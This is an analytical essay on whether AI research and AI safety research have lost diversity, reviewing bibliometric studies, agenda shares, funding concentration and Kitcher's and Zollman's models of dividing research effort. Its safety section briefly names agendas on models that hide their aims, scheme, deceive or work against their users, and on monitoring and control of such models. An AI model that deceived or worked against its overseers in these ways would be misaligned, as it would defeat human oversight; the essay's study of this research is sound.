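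Some of the difference is in subject matter. Companies published relatively more on recommendation systems, advertising and software for graphics chips, while universities published more on medical scans, epidemics and law. The sectors also used different methods. Companies favoured reinforcement learning and recurrent networks (a type of neural network for sequences), while universities favoured swarm optimisation, which searches for solutions by imitating flocks of animals. Company papers were also less likely to involve symbolic methods.

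The evidence is weaker at the level of individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each over 2018–2020, adjusting for how much each published. Companies scored lower on eight of the nine versions, but only two of the differences were clearly distinguishable from zero. The team also reported stronger effects for companies in models that gave every organisation its own baseline. Those estimates add little, because a company remains a company throughout the period, so the models cannot separate the effect of being a company from the organisation's baseline.

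The same models suggest that diversity within organisations tended to rise while diversity across the whole field stalled. Both can happen if organisations become more alike or if less diverse organisations publish a growing share of the papers. But the evidence for a rise within organisations is too weak to rely on. Only two of the 18 estimates of the yearly trend are statistically significant at the usual threshold, and those two cover only three years, the last of which is incomplete.

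Some universities' research may be as narrow as the companies'. After adjustment for size, the least diverse organisations included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, as well as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. Those four universities were among the companies' most frequent partners. Papers involving companies received about twice as many citations as others, even after Klinger and colleagues accounted for the papers' age and topics. Companies could therefore be steering other researchers towards their own interests. Showing this would require following researchers before and after they began working with a company.

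Growth in companies' share of research cannot explain why diversity levelled off. The 15 most active companies took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, but just under a fifth in early 2020. They published as much as before, but everyone else published more.

### Computer science shifts towards AI

Lu and colleagues analyzed 7.18 million papers from across computer science, published from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year. The coefficient stayed close to 0.26 until 2017 and then rose to 0.33 by 2025, which means that a smaller share of keywords accounted for more of the use. Citations also became more concentrated, and their Gini coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

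Growth in the number of papers could produce a rise of this size. Suppose a field has 3,500 common keywords and a million rare ones. In a year with 57,000 papers, each common keyword appears in 20 papers and each rare one in half a paper on average, so most rare ones do not appear. The Gini coefficient of the keywords that do appear is 0.26. If the number of papers doubles and nothing else changes, the coefficient rises to 0.33, because each common keyword appears in 40 papers while many more rare ones appear once or twice.

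Growth explains the timing less well, because computer science also grew before 2017. For growth to be the whole explanation, something must have offset its effect for 27 years and then stopped.

It is also unclear what the coefficient measures. Lu and colleagues scored a word as distinctive if it was frequent in one abstract and rare in the other abstracts of that year. A word such as "neural" scores lower as more abstracts use it, so their method partly hides convergence on a shared approach. But AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 to over 55 per cent between 2017 and 2025, which would make AI keywords more dominant even if AI research were as diverse as before.

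Researchers also moved into AI more often than out of it. Lu and colleagues assigned 3.7 million authors to AI, systems or theory according to where they published most each year, and counted a move whenever an author's label changed. Of 918,862 moves, 53.8 per cent ended in AI. Those moves must have started in another field, so at most 46.2 per cent of all moves started in AI. AI therefore gained at least about 70,000 more moves than it lost, a smaller net inflow than one might infer from the 53.8 per cent figure. Someone who alternates between AI and systems papers from year to year would also be counted several times.

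Lu and colleagues describe the typical researcher who moves into AI as mid-career, because the probability of moving peaks at an "age" of 31.8. Their supplement defines age as years since an author's first publication, so the peak comes near the end of most careers. Many of those who moved may still be younger, since there are more young researchers. But if experienced researchers are the most likely to move, AI has gained people who know other methods well and could perhaps revive them.

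The AI group in this study includes logical reasoning, planning, fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth) and evolutionary algorithms, so a researcher who moves into AI may not be moving into deep learning. For example, a database specialist who took up symbolic planning would count toward the rush into AI while making AI more diverse.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method that growth cannot distort in the same way. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, including 440,000 in computer science, and recorded how often each paper used each of millions of technical terms. For each discipline and year, they then drew 100,000 random pairs of papers and calculated the average distance between the two papers in a pair, on a scale from 0 (identical use of terms) to 1 (no terms in common). This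 average does not depend systematically on the number of papers in a year.

Computer science papers grew steadily more alike over the decade, while mathematics and physics papers hardly changed. The average distance between computer science papers fell by 0.016, from about 0.98. When the average distance is close to 1, even a small fall represents a large loss of diversity. The measure is a Rao-Stirling index in which every paper is its own category, so it converts to an effective number of order 2. That number drops from 50 to 28, or by 44 per cent, when the average distance falls from 0.98 to 0.964. The exact figures depend on the starting level, but the change is clearly not trivial.

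Part of this convergence may reflect how authors write and cite. In the health and life sciences, Bekkerman and colleagues found that an apparent decline largely disappeared when they removed 105 phrases found in standard notices about licences, data and authors' roles. They did not apply a similar filter to computer science. The terms below come from their ranking of the most common terms in computer science papers.

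| Term | Rank in 2015 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Information Processing Systems | 107 | 15 |
| Association for Computational Linguistics | 519 | 86 |
| Fine tuning | 771 | 41 |
| Learning rate | 249 | 46 |
| Batch size | below 1,000 | 60 |
| Data mining | 85 | 239 |
| Image processing | 133 | 491 |

The first two are the names of a conference and a society that runs conferences. They probably come mostly from reference lists, which nearly doubled in length over the decade. The next three are about training. Learning rate and batch size are settings that researchers choose when they train a neural network for any purpose, and fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Their rise suggests that some of the convergence is in methods and not just in subjects.

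AI may also be narrowing other sciences. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, including biology, physics and medicine. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but batches of papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics, measured by how far the papers lay from the centre of their batch in a language model's map of topics. The finding is a reason to worry about science, but it is not evidence that AI research has settled on one approach. The study deliberately left out computer science and mathematics, the fields that develop AI methods, and the range of problems scientists study can change independently of the range of AI methods they use. For example, biologists could all turn to problems with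 plentiful data while using ever more varied AI methods.

### Are new ideas running out?

Lu and colleagues make a stronger claim than the other teams, arguing that each breakthrough in AI uses up the variety of ideas that the next one would have to come from. To test this, they treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun enters the count when it first becomes stable (used in at least ten papers in two consecutive years), leaves after three years without being stable, and can later return.

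The share of newborn nouns rose sharply around the success of the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and again around the invention of the transformer in 2017, then fell each time. Noun deaths also came in waves, sometimes with a delay. AI had more births and fewer deaths than the rest of computer science, and its lead grew with the second wave.

A noun is a poor stand-in for an idea, however. "Transformer", "attention" and "diffusion" were all ordinary technical words before AI researchers gave them new meanings, so some of the most important recent ideas may not have counted as births, while the name of a new product or virus would. A noun can also die out while researchers keep using the idea under another name. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with different software and with phrases instead of single nouns, and found the same waves. Using phrases can catch "diffusion model",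 but it does not solve the problem of renaming.

The waves also have a less worrying explanation. A successful invention needs many new terms at first, and later papers can reuse them. The birth rate would then fall because researchers had agreed on a vocabulary, even if they were still having new ideas.

The evidence for exhaustion comes from the number of nouns that are alive at any time. Lu and colleagues compared it to an animal population that grows until its habitat can support no more. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each of three periods (before 2012, 2012–2017 and after 2017):

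L(t) = n₀ + K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here n₀ is the starting level, K is the number of nouns the breakthrough can add, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the year of fastest growth. The ceiling, or carrying capacity, is n₀ + K. From a later year t_d, an extra factor of e^(−r_d(t − t_d)) makes the curve decline at a rate r_d. For example, if the number of nouns starts at a ceiling of 15,000 and declines at 2 per cent a year, about 14,100 remain after three years.

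The ceiling rose with each breakthrough, and the number of living nouns then dropped below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The count seems to have started bending down again since large language models arrived, but Lu and colleagues say this period is too short for a definite conclusion.

These fits are weak evidence for a ceiling. The curve has six adjustable numbers and the period from 2012 to 2017 contains at most six yearly counts, so the curve could fit almost any counts closely, even if the underlying theory were wrong. The last few years are also unreliable. A noun needs ten papers in the following year to count as stable, so nobody can yet apply the rule to 2025. The data come from December 2025, and if the database still lacked some of that year's papers, some nouns would have failed the test for 2024. Both problems would tend to push the curve down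 at the end.

Lu and colleagues found similar waves in structural biology, after better electron microscopes and then the AI program AlphaFold transformed the study of proteins. Since the microscopes came from academic research, the pattern does not seem to depend on companies. But the same method could produce the same errors in both fields. Evidence that later breakthroughs drew on fewer earlier ideas would be more convincing, but the noun counts do not test for this.

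*More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared the wording of papers directly. It took 300 papers a year in each of eight fields and searched for passages that resembled any in 3,000 papers from the previous five years. The share of text with such a match was stable at 0.43 per cent until 2020 and reached 1.34 per cent in 2025. In machine learning the share nearly tripled, even after Doron-Arad and Mossel removed generic passages. They think writing with the help of language models is a plausible cause but could not establish this.

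Shared wording can make research look less diverse than it is, but probably does not explain the whole trend in computer science. Bekkerman and colleagues found that papers were already growing more alike in 2015, and that the change slowed slightly after 2022.

### The studies count topics, not approaches

The four studies that cover AI or computer science differ in what they include, which explains some of their disagreements.

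| Study | Papers covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | AI on arXiv, to August 2020 | Topic diversity rose after 2012 and levelled off from 2017 |
| Lu and colleagues | Computer science, 1990–2025 | Keyword use was stable until 2017, then became more concentrated |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Computer science on arXiv, 2015–2025 | Papers grew steadily more alike |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five AI conferences, 2017–2025 | Language and diffusion models surged |

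None of the three studies found that diversity has grown since 2017. For the years just before, the first found that diversity was rising, the second that it was stable, and the third that it was falling. These results can all be true. If AI expanded into new subjects while also making up a larger share of computer science, AI would become more diverse and computer science less so. For example, if AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 to 55 per cent, the probability that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI would rise from 16 to 30 per cent. That would make the average pair of papers more similar, even if AI papers were no more alike than before.

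The four results that agree after 2017 are also less independent than they look, because all four teams analysed the words of published papers and two used arXiv. If companies stopped publishing certain kinds of work, or if authors adopted the same fashionable terms, all four results could be wrong in the same direction. Lu and colleagues also have evidence from citations and researchers' moves between subfields, but it reveals little about approaches. Citations can concentrate on a few papers without concentrating on one approach, and the team assigned researchers to subfields by the topics of their papers.

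None of the studies sorted papers by approach. Klinger and colleagues came closest. They reported that symbolic topics had lost share and that companies avoided them, but they did not calculate a diversity index for approaches alone. Neural-network terms like "batch size" have also spread. Together, these findings make it likely that the diversity of approaches has fallen since 2012, probably by more than the diversity of topics. They do not show by how much, or whether the minority approaches have fewer researchers than before or just a smaller share of a much larger field.

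Khanbayov and Kurban have published topic labels for every paper in their collection. If someone also labelled each paper by approach, the data would show how far the language-model papers of 2025 replaced symbolic and statistical work, and how far they merely replaced work on other kinds of neural network.

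## What the measurements show for AI safety research

AI safety research has grown from a handful of papers a year at the leading machine-learning conferences to about a thousand, and these papers cover more agendas (lines of safety research with their own aims and methods) than before. But most of the growth has been in work on current AI models. Abstract theory has barely grown, so its share of papers has fallen sharply. Whether safety research has narrowed therefore depends on whether one measures the number of agendas or how much their assumptions overlap.

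### From nine papers to a thousand

The 2,328 safety papers used earlier to illustrate the diversity measures came from the 55,794 papers that the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% |

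Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found similar growth in 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). They used one language model to pick out 3,172 possible safety papers and another to remove those in which safety was only a side issue, which left 2,182. The two counts are not fully independent, because both relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that saw only titles and abstracts.

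The papers from the three conferences fall into 17 subdomains. Nine papers cannot cover them all, so variety had to rise as the field grew. Rarefaction estimates how much variety would rise from growth alone. If the mix of research had been the same every year, nine random papers would have covered about five subdomains on average, and 999 papers about sixteen. So a tripling of variety would not be evidence that researchers had broadened their interests.

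Some agendas do seem to be new. The number of papers on monitoring, on deception by AI models and on tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost zero. This makes sense, since few models in 2019 were capable enough for such work to seem urgent.

### The main agendas

The table gives each agenda's share of safety papers in the two counts.

| Agenda | What researchers do | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
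|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study what happens inside a trained model | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to trick them | 12.8% | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 12.3% | 19.3% |
| Safeguards | Build filters that block harmful requests and answers | 8.5% | 5.7% |
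| Scalable oversight | Supervise models whose work is hard for people to check | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Monitoring | Watch a model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems that interact | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Study whether models hide their aims | 1.5% | 0.6% |
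| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of agents and their goals | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Control | Get useful work safely from a model that may be working against its users | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Model organisms | Create models with a known flaw in order to study it | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Interpretability is the largest agenda in both counts, and most of the others are tiny. The counts give different shares for adversarial robustness and red-teaming, but the two agendas together make up 25 per cent of the papers in each count. Work on attacks overlaps with work on defences, so the classifiers probably divided these papers differently.

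The diversity score depends on whether adversarial robustness and red-teaming count as one subdomain or two. When they are counted separately, the effective number of subdomains at order 2 is 6.1 for the three conferences and 4.9 for the ten. Merging them lowers these numbers to 5.1 and 4.4 and narrows the gap by about two fifths.

Some well-known agendas hardly appear. The three conferences accepted nine papers on control in eight years. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risks combined, although public arguments for safety research emphasize catastrophic risks.

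These low numbers partly reflect where people publish. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 707 papers from arXiv but 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers share shorter pieces. An annual review of technical safety research listed 22 papers and posts on control for the year to November 2025. Someone who looked only at conferences might conclude that almost nobody worked on control.

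### What counts as safety

The counts also differ on which agenda was largest in the early years. At the three conferences, adversarial robustness led from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro found that "interpretability and understanding", a group that also includes monitoring, fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025.

Much of this conflict probably arises because Silva and Oduro counted adversarial robustness as safety research only if it concerned language models or agents. They put robustness work on narrow image-recognition models in a separate class for reliability. Much of the robustness research of 2020 dealt with image recognition, so this rule excluded it. They did count interpretability research on toy models if it gave general insight into how models work.

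The paper counts are also very small. The 55.9 per cent share is 19 of 34 papers, so reclassifying one paper would change it by about three percentage points. Silva and Oduro marked shares based on fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

Shares of safety papers can be misleading because a topic's share can fall while its number of papers grows. Agent foundations fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent of safety papers between 2020 and 2025, although its count rose from six papers to about eight. Interpretability and understanding lost two fifths of its share while growing from 19 papers to about 417.

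A broader definition of safety greatly changes which papers count as safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) included most work on robustness, uncertainty and verification. When Silva and Oduro applied their narrower definition to 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, only 27 per cent qualified.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023, found by searching for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which can make a classifier unreliable. This work also fits the definition in ETO's *how we define ai safety tools*, which covers research on making AI systems do their jobs in the real world with minimal side effects.

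If a study counts robustness research as safety only when it concerns language models or agents, safety research will look converged on language models partly because the definition excludes robustness research on other kinds of AI. Silva and Oduro reasonably chose this definition because they wanted to study the one that leading AI companies use in their safety policies. But finding out whether safety researchers have abandoned other kinds of AI would require adding the excluded papers back.

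### The split between safety and ethics

Many researchers who study harm from AI belong to the AI ethics community rather than the safety community. AI ethics deals with problems such as discrimination, privacy and accountability, usually in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller examined how often the two communities work together, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified authors by the safety and ethics keywords in their papers, then built a network linking coauthors.

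The study measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, and found that 83.1 per cent of links joined two authors of the same kind. Some of these links would occur by chance. Of the links involving safety authors, 73.5 per cent went to other safety authors, and of those involving ethics authors, 68.2 per cent went to other ethics authors. These figures imply that random links would have given a homophily of about 51 per cent. The separation is therefore real, but less extreme than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests on its own.

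The three percentages fit together exactly if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. But Roytburg and Miller labelled 51 per cent of the authors in their network as mixed, so the calculation seems either to leave out the people most likely to connect the communities or to count them as safety or ethics authors.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the safety and ethics communities depends on a few people, but most of this dependence is a feature of the whole network rather than of the boundary between the two communities. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent.

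Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found a similar separation in the content of papers. They used a language model to score how far 3,536 papers engaged with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. The model placed 95.4 per cent of the papers in the category for those that did little of either. Yet both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and ways to learn what people value.

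This kind of separation can preserve diversity because, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note, each community can pursue its own ideas without diluting them in a forced synthesis. But it can also leave each community with a narrow view of harm. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because Silva and Oduro classified most work on social bias as ethics. To allow for that, they separately checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

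### Companies and funders

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did far more of the work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for research on risky uses of AI and problems that arise after release, such as medical and financial applications, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These topics appeared in only 4 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI and only 6 per cent of the universities'.

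Some of the gap may exist because companies don't publish all their safety work. They filter and moderate the output of their models, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on these practices. Their study covered only generative AI, so it cannot show whether safety researchers have moved away from other kinds of AI.

The companies' priorities could still influence other researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. If academics choose topics that build on the most cited work, the companies' preference for alignment and testing could spread even without company funding.

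Philanthropic funding is highly concentrated. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, received credit in 120 safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. These are minimum figures, since the search for funders could miss acknowledgements deep in an appendix.

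However, 120 papers are only about 5 per cent of the safety papers with available full texts. About a quarter of the safety papers with full texts had a confirmed link to at least one listed safety organisation or funder. That share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, because most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety community. One foundation dominates philanthropic support, but philanthropy supports only a limited part of the field.

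The money is less concentrated than the acknowledgements suggest. Itemised grants to AI safety since 2014 total about $764 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for $177 million of this, the UK's AI Security Institute and its predecessors for $159 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $144 million. At order 2, the funding is as concentrated as if 6.7 funders had given equal amounts. That number is approximate because some of the government figures are announced budgets, not money spent.

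Dependence on one foundation is likely to matter most for agendas that companies have little reason to pay for. Companies and investors support interpretability, but if a foundation stopped funding research on abstract theories of agents, there might be no other large donor to replace it.

### More agendas, fewer kinds of system

People commonly read this evidence as showing either that safety research has converged on current language models or that it has more agendas than ever.

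The annual review mentioned above seems to support the second reading, since it lists about 70 agendas for the year to November 2025. According to its *Methodology*, an agenda may be defined by similar methods, similar aims or simply a group of leaders and collaborators. Agendas range from tightly organised programmes to "iterative alignment", the enormous, leaderless effort to improve models by adjusting them during and after training.

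The list grew from about 200 links to papers, posts and organisations in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers attribute this partly to the field's growth and partly to a more thorough search. They estimate that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year, which would have raised 300 links to only 360, so most of the increase in 2025 came from the search. They also change the categories every year, so the number of agendas is not a reliable measure of variety over time.

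A timeline of 323 events in the field's history, from 2005 to mid-2026, has the same weakness. It counts the events that someone collected, and the search was much more thorough for recent years. Foundations and strategy account for 67 per cent of the events before 2014 (six of only nine) but 6 per cent of those from 2024 onwards, while technical research rose to about 60 per cent. The timeline also shows a record 24 new organisations in 2024, many of them small specialist groups.

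An agenda can also disappear from such lists because it succeeded. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, has roots in safety research and became a standard way to train commercial language models. The number of arXiv papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. If a classifier labels this work as ordinary engineering, safety research will look less diverse even though the work continues.

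Silva and Oduro's figures show how both readings can be true of the same papers. They divided their safety subdomains into seven groups. One can instead sort the papers into two categories, separating agent foundations, which needs no particular kind of AI system, from everything else. The table shows the effective numbers of order 2.

| Categories | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven groups of agendas | 2.6–2.8 | 3.1–4.4 |
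| Agent foundations and everything else | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The figures for the seven groups are ranges because the published shares combine some of the groups. With only 34 papers in 2020, the increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a fall. With two categories, the number drops almost to its minimum of 1. Safety researchers now divide their effort more evenly among ways of studying trained models, but nearly all of them study such models.

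"Everything else" is a crude category, since it includes research on governance as well as on models. For a better test, an analyst could record what kind of system each paper studies, how its authors expect the system to fail and what evidence they use. Safety research already looks fairly uniform in the evidence it uses. Silva and Oduro found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, and about 1 per cent studied people. For ethics papers, the figures were 69 and 11 per cent.

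Researchers' expectations about failure may vary more than their agendas suggest. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "alignment". A model may count as aligned if it reliably does what its developers want, if it avoids making society worse, or if it does not pursue goals of its own that could lead it to take power from humans.

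These meanings can conflict. Making a model state fewer falsehoods improves its reliability and reduces misinformation. But someone worried about a takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, and therefore more dangerous if its goals are wrong. Both camps could publish papers that a classifier would label "alignment training". So the evidence that researchers have converged on the kind of system they study is much stronger than the evidence that they have converged on the dangers they have in mind.

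### Should safety research follow the dominant paradigm?

Safety researchers have good reason to study the systems that companies build, because a safety method for a kind of AI that nobody uses doesn't protect anyone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out in *AI Safety for Everyone* that safety engineering has always developed in response to new technology, including aircraft, medicines and the internet.

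Current models also make experiments possible. A red team can attack a safeguard and find out within days that it fails, whereas a theory about idealised agents may go untested for years. If more advanced AI develops from today's language models, much of what researchers learn now should still apply. On this view, the decline in agent foundations' share is a sensible response to better information about what advanced AI will look like.

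The main argument against following the paradigm is that AI might change. Interpretability, the largest agenda, is among the most exposed to this risk, because many of its tools assume that a model works by doing arithmetic on large tables of numbers and might be useless for a system built on different principles. Red-teamers, by contrast, can attack any system whose behaviour they can observe, and control researchers could probably keep many of their precautions.

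Researchers who take current models as given also have less influence over what gets built. Some agendas aim to replace these models with systems that are safer by design. One proposed system would produce plans or programs with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification. Another, called Scientist AI, would help people understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. Such designs need years of development before they could compete with current models, and work on making language models safer does little to advance them.

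Safety research may strengthen the current paradigm. RLHF made language models both better behaved and more useful as products. This is probably good for safety if language models are going to dominate anyway, but it also makes it harder for any safer alternative to catch up, as Arthur's theory of increasing returns predicts.

Given these arguments, it would still be reasonable for most safety researchers to work on current models while a minority developed theory and alternative designs. Agent foundations, with about eight of 1,282 conference papers in 2025, looks too small to fill that role. But conferences again give an incomplete picture, since theory and safety by design account for about a tenth of the papers and posts in the annual review, although some of that theory also concerns neural networks. Whether a tenth is enough depends on how quickly those researchers could train others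 if the paradigm changed, which paper counts cannot measure.

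## Judging whether convergence is premature

A diversity score cannot show by itself that a field has converged too early. If everyone works on one approach, the effective number of approaches is 1, whether that approach deserves all the effort or researchers gave up on a better one after a brief trial. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much each approach would gain from more researchers and how thoroughly the alternatives have been tested. Philosophers and economists have built models that turn this information into a standard for judging convergence, but each model depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

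### When a field should divide its effort

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes hypothetical chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can either study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the photographs are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. The photographs don't reveal the structure, and the chemists never find it. Each of them made a sensible choice, but if a few had built models, the community might still have found the structure.

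Kitcher gave formulas for how the chance of success grows with the number of researchers, n. One of them is

P = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the approach's potential, the chance of success it would have with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly additional researchers realise that potential. The first few researchers add the most. Realising half of the potential takes 14 researchers if k is 0.05 and 69 if k is 0.01.

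Suppose that 100 researchers choose between approach A, with a potential of 0.6, and approach B, with a potential of 0.2, and that the two approaches succeed or fail independently. If k is 0.05 and 70 researchers choose A, then A succeeds with probability 0.582 and B with probability 0.155. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.582) × (1 − 0.155) = 0.647. The table shows this chance for other divisions of the researchers and for a lower k.

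| Researchers on A and B | Effective number of approaches (order 2) | Chance of success, k = 0.05 | Chance of success, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 1.0 | 0.596 | 0.379 |
| 90 and 10 | 1.2 | 0.625 | 0.368 |
| 70 and 30 | 1.7 | 0.647 | 0.338 |
| 50 and 50 | 2.0 | 0.633 | 0.296 |

When k is 0.05, a split near 70/30 is best, and putting everyone on A lowers the chance of success by five percentage points. When k is 0.01, putting everyone on A is best, and the 70/30 split lowers the chance by four points. An effective number of 1, with everyone on A, is therefore a mistake when k is 0.05 but right when k is 0.01.

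The difference comes from what the last 30 researchers can add. When k is 0.05, the first 70 bring A close to its maximum chance of success, so another 30 would raise that chance by only 0.014. The same 30 would have a 0.155 chance of success on B. When k is 0.01, they would add 0.077 to A's chance but would have only a 0.052 chance on B.

Anyone judging a convergence should therefore first ask whether the dominant approach still has much to gain from more researchers. If it doesn't, someone should work on the alternative even if it is unlikely to succeed. When k is 0.05, it is worth moving at least one researcher from A to B if B's potential is above about 1 per cent. When k is 0.01, that threshold rises to about 36 per cent.

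The size of the field also matters. Because k and n appear only as a product, 500 researchers with a k of 0.01 face the same choice as 100 with a k of 0.05. A field that grows fivefold may therefore need more diversity than before, even if its approaches are just as promising. The leading AI conferences have grown more than fivefold since 2017.

The best split also depends on whether the approaches tend to fail together. Kitcher assumed that at most one could succeed, which makes diversity more valuable. Under that assumption, with a k of 0.05, the best split is 61/39 and the chance of success is 0.743. But if B fails whenever A fails, nobody should work on B. A second neural network design may offer little more protection than such a B, so a measure of disparity is useful here.

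For approaches that need a critical mass, Kitcher also considered the function P = p(3x² − 2x³), where x is the number of researchers divided by the number needed to realise the approach's full potential. If an approach needs 20 researchers, four realise only about 10 per cent of its potential. So an approach can still appear in the data, with a small share of papers, without getting a real test.

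These calculations assume that the field knows p and k, and nobody knows either for symbolic reasoning or any other rival of deep learning.

### How long the alternatives should last

A model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman does not assume that researchers know each method's odds of success. They choose between two methods, like gamblers facing two slot machines. Each round, they use the method that looks better to them, see how often it works, and update their beliefs. They learn about a method only when somebody uses it.

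Suppose a scientist believes that one method works 25 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent, when the true rates are 80 and 75 per cent. The scientist will choose the second method, find that it works about as well as expected, and never discover that the first is better. A whole community can make the same mistake if unlucky early results discourage everyone from using the better method. Zollman was thinking of research on stomach ulcers, where one influential study led most researchers to abandon the correct theory that bacteria caused the disease.

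In his simulations, the two methods had success rates of 50 and 49.9 per cent, and scientists ran 1,000 trials a round for up to 10,000 rounds. Groups in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, because shared results led the well-connected groups to abandon the better method too soon. Stubbornness had a similar benefit, because scientists with very strong initial beliefs kept testing methods that others would have dropped. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree at all.

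Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. By this standard, one would expect diversity to fall in a healthy field that has finished comparing its options. Whether convergence is premature depends on how much the losing approach was tested before the fall, which a diversity index for a single year cannot show.

In the model, each method has a fixed success rate, but real approaches to AI improve as people work on them, so a poor early result is even weaker evidence of what they could become. The advantage of limited communication also shrinks when the better method is easy to recognise, and slower agreement has its own drawbacks.

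Other simulations have proved unreliable. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) found errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's well-known model, which seemed to show why scientists should divide their labour. It also argued that deliberately seeking novel approaches may not be the best strategy. Simulations can show how a field might settle too early, but they can't establish how many years or researchers AI should devote to exploring alternatives before it converges.

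Even when the history is known, whether an approach was tested enough depends on whether one measures testing in years of work or in computing power. Symbolic reasoning dominated AI for decades, but no symbolic program has had anything close to the computing power of today's largest language models.

### Whether researchers will spread out unprompted

A field might not need anyone to manage its diversity if researchers had reason to avoid crowded approaches. Kitcher showed how ambition could provide one. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being the winner. The more researchers use a method, the smaller each one's chance of winning if it succeeds. In the example with a k of 0.05, they would settle at about 85 on A and 15 on B, which gives a 0.635 chance of success, close to the best possible. When k is 0.01, everyone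 would stay on A, which is also the best allocation.

This mechanism can fail when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers. Suppose that A and B each need 20 researchers to reach their full potential, and all 100 are working on A. Each researcher has a 0.6 per cent chance of winning the prize. One who moved to B alone would have a chance of about 0.15 per cent, but if 20 moved together, each would have a 1 per cent chance. The community's chance of success would also rise, from 60 to 68 per cent. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors could help because they can move a whole group at once.

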